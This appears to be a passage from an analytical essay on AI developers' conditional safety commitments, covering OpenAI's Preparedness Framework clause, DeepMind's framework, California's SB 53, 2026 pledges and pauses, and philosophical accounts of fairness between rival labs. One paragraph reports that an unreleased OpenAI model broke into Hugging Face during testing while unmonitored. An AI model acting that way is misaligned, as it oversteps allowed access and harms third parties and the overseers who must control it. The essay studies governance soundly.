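OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards in a particular area if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its requirements only if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It must also share information to support its claim that they are more protective.

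OpenAI reasons that such a release could make the world more dangerous and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that danger. This is sometimes true. If a rival has already given everybody a tool for designing a particular weapon, one more refusal from OpenAI may protect nobody. But the condition about overall risk then matters most, because safeguards that still prevent some harm are worth having even when a competitor has none, just as Alder's 4,000 switches still prevent fires.

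Staying safer than the rival is a much weaker condition. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, and two developers with this clause score 8 while a third company scores 3. If both developers drop to 4, each is still safer than the third company, but the public has lost half the protection they gave it. If the third company then falls to 1, both can fall to 2. Without the condition about overall risk, the least careful company would in effect set everyone's standard, as happens between the two teams in the racing model.

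Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it, and named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among those who responded. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, judged the new framework clearly better than the old one, but thought it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

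OpenAI's internal safety group may also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not separately require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly, so a competitor's carelessness could affect a decision without OpenAI invoking the clause that requires an announcement.

Companies can also misjudge their own safety, as well as a rival's. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A company in that position should be cautious about announcing that its safeguards are still better than a rival's.

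Google DeepMind takes a third approach in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. In the February 2025 version, it described the safety of advanced AI as a global public good and said that some precautions do much less for society unless the whole industry adopts them. It recommended these precautions to all developers and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This is reasonable for a precaution such as guarding a model against theft, if thieves can steal an equally capable model elsewhere. It is less convincing for precautions that protect people from DeepMind's own model. A critic can also object that if every developer waits for the others, nobody starts, even though each would have been willing to join in.

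### Changing a published framework in California

These policies are voluntary, but California has made some published commitments legally binding. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest requirements on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A company may change its framework, but it must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

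A developer may therefore revise its framework to lower a standard if it does so openly and gives its reasons, but it is in breach if it leaves the standard on its website and ignores it. The law doesn't require good reasons. It also allows the developer up to 30 days after the change to explain it, so other companies may hear of it too late to alter their plans. Anthropic promises earlier notice for its own policy, with each new version published on or before the day it takes effect.

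SB 53 may not cover the promises that people argue about most. OpenAI addresses its legal obligations separately in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which says the company will use the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, including where it goes beyond the law. Anthropic also handles such requirements in separate compliance documents. Changing the voluntary policy therefore does not necessarily change the framework that California enforces.

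Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. If a developer quietly broke its framework and took customers from a more careful company, that company could report the violation, but the state would collect any penalty. It would still be unclear whether the careful company had a moral complaint, as it is for Alder.

### Pledges and pauses since September 2026

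In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", without making this conditional on what anyone else did. Sam Altman of OpenAI then pledged that his company would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. It isn't obvious that the pledge gave Anthropic a claim against OpenAI, since Anthropic had already committed itself and gave up nothing in return. But the word "match" suggests that OpenAI's commitment depends on Anthropic's. If Anthropic ended its evaluators' access, OpenAI could say that there was nothing left to match, though it would still have to answer to everyone else who had heard the pledge.

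Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. As with the heater makers' joint pledge, whether one signatory could demand that another keep its auditor depends on whether the companies made their promises to one another or only to the president and the public.

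Developers have also accepted some large burdens without waiting for their rivals to do the same. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, described a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and said that the largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The company's new monitoring used roughly 20% of the computing power it was monitoring. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that it was also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that needed more time to meet the company's own standards.

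Anthropic went further at the end of that month. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models. Amodei called the delays costly.

These steps weaken the claim that a developer can do nothing alone. They don't refute Anthropic's argument for its revised policy, because a company that can slow down for six weeks may not be able to do so for two years. OpenAI was also responding partly to its own failures, so it had reasons to slow down that a careful company with a careless rival wouldn't have.

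Amodei (2026) thinks that careful companies can also put pressure on careless ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and that after a few have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If this is right, a company that copies its rivals' lower standards gives up its best means of raising them. However, the evidence is Amodei's own account, and he admits that this works better for a company in the lead, which also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

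Both companies have asked for common rules, as Alder might. Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. OpenAI has called for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Such proposals fit the argument that a company can't safely hold out alone, since a company that accepted this argument would want everyone to be required to slow down together. As with Alder's switch, legislators should check whether the rules would be easier to meet for the companies that proposed them than for others.

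### Three answers to one revision

In its revised policy, Anthropic doesn't accuse any rival of wronging it, and says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Suppose it did arise, and a competitor with much weaker safeguards lawfully trained a model as capable as Anthropic's and won customers because it didn't wait.

On Dworkin's or Ripstein's view, Anthropic would have no complaint of its own, since it never owned those customers. Someone who believes in a right to fair treatment would ask whether the competitor had accepted a shared standard. Anthropic's conditional commitments wouldn't show this, because a company doesn't join a scheme when its rival publishes a policy. The competitor's signature on the accord might show it, if the accord covered the precaution that the competitor dropped. On Cornell's account, Anthropic could have a complaint even without a right to fair treatment,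 if it lost customers because of conduct that the competitor couldn't justify to the public.

None of these answers would decide whether Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, which protect the public. Its justification would be no stronger or weaker if the competitor had wronged nobody. If the competitor had honestly concluded, after careful tests, that the danger was small, Anthropic would still have to choose between pausing and keeping up, and make the same two predictions about its influence and the risk.

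Suppose a smaller rival copied Anthropic's old commitment to pause and is now the only company keeping it. Dworkin would not think the revision wronged that rival. The rival also seems to have had no right to make Anthropic keep the policy, a public document that Anthropic had reserved the power to change. Anthropic did say in 2024 that it hoped to offer an example from which others "might draw inspiration", but inviting people to copy a policy is different from asking them to spend money in reliance on it. Cornell would ask whether the rival had lost anything because of the revision, and whether Anthropic could justify the change to the public.
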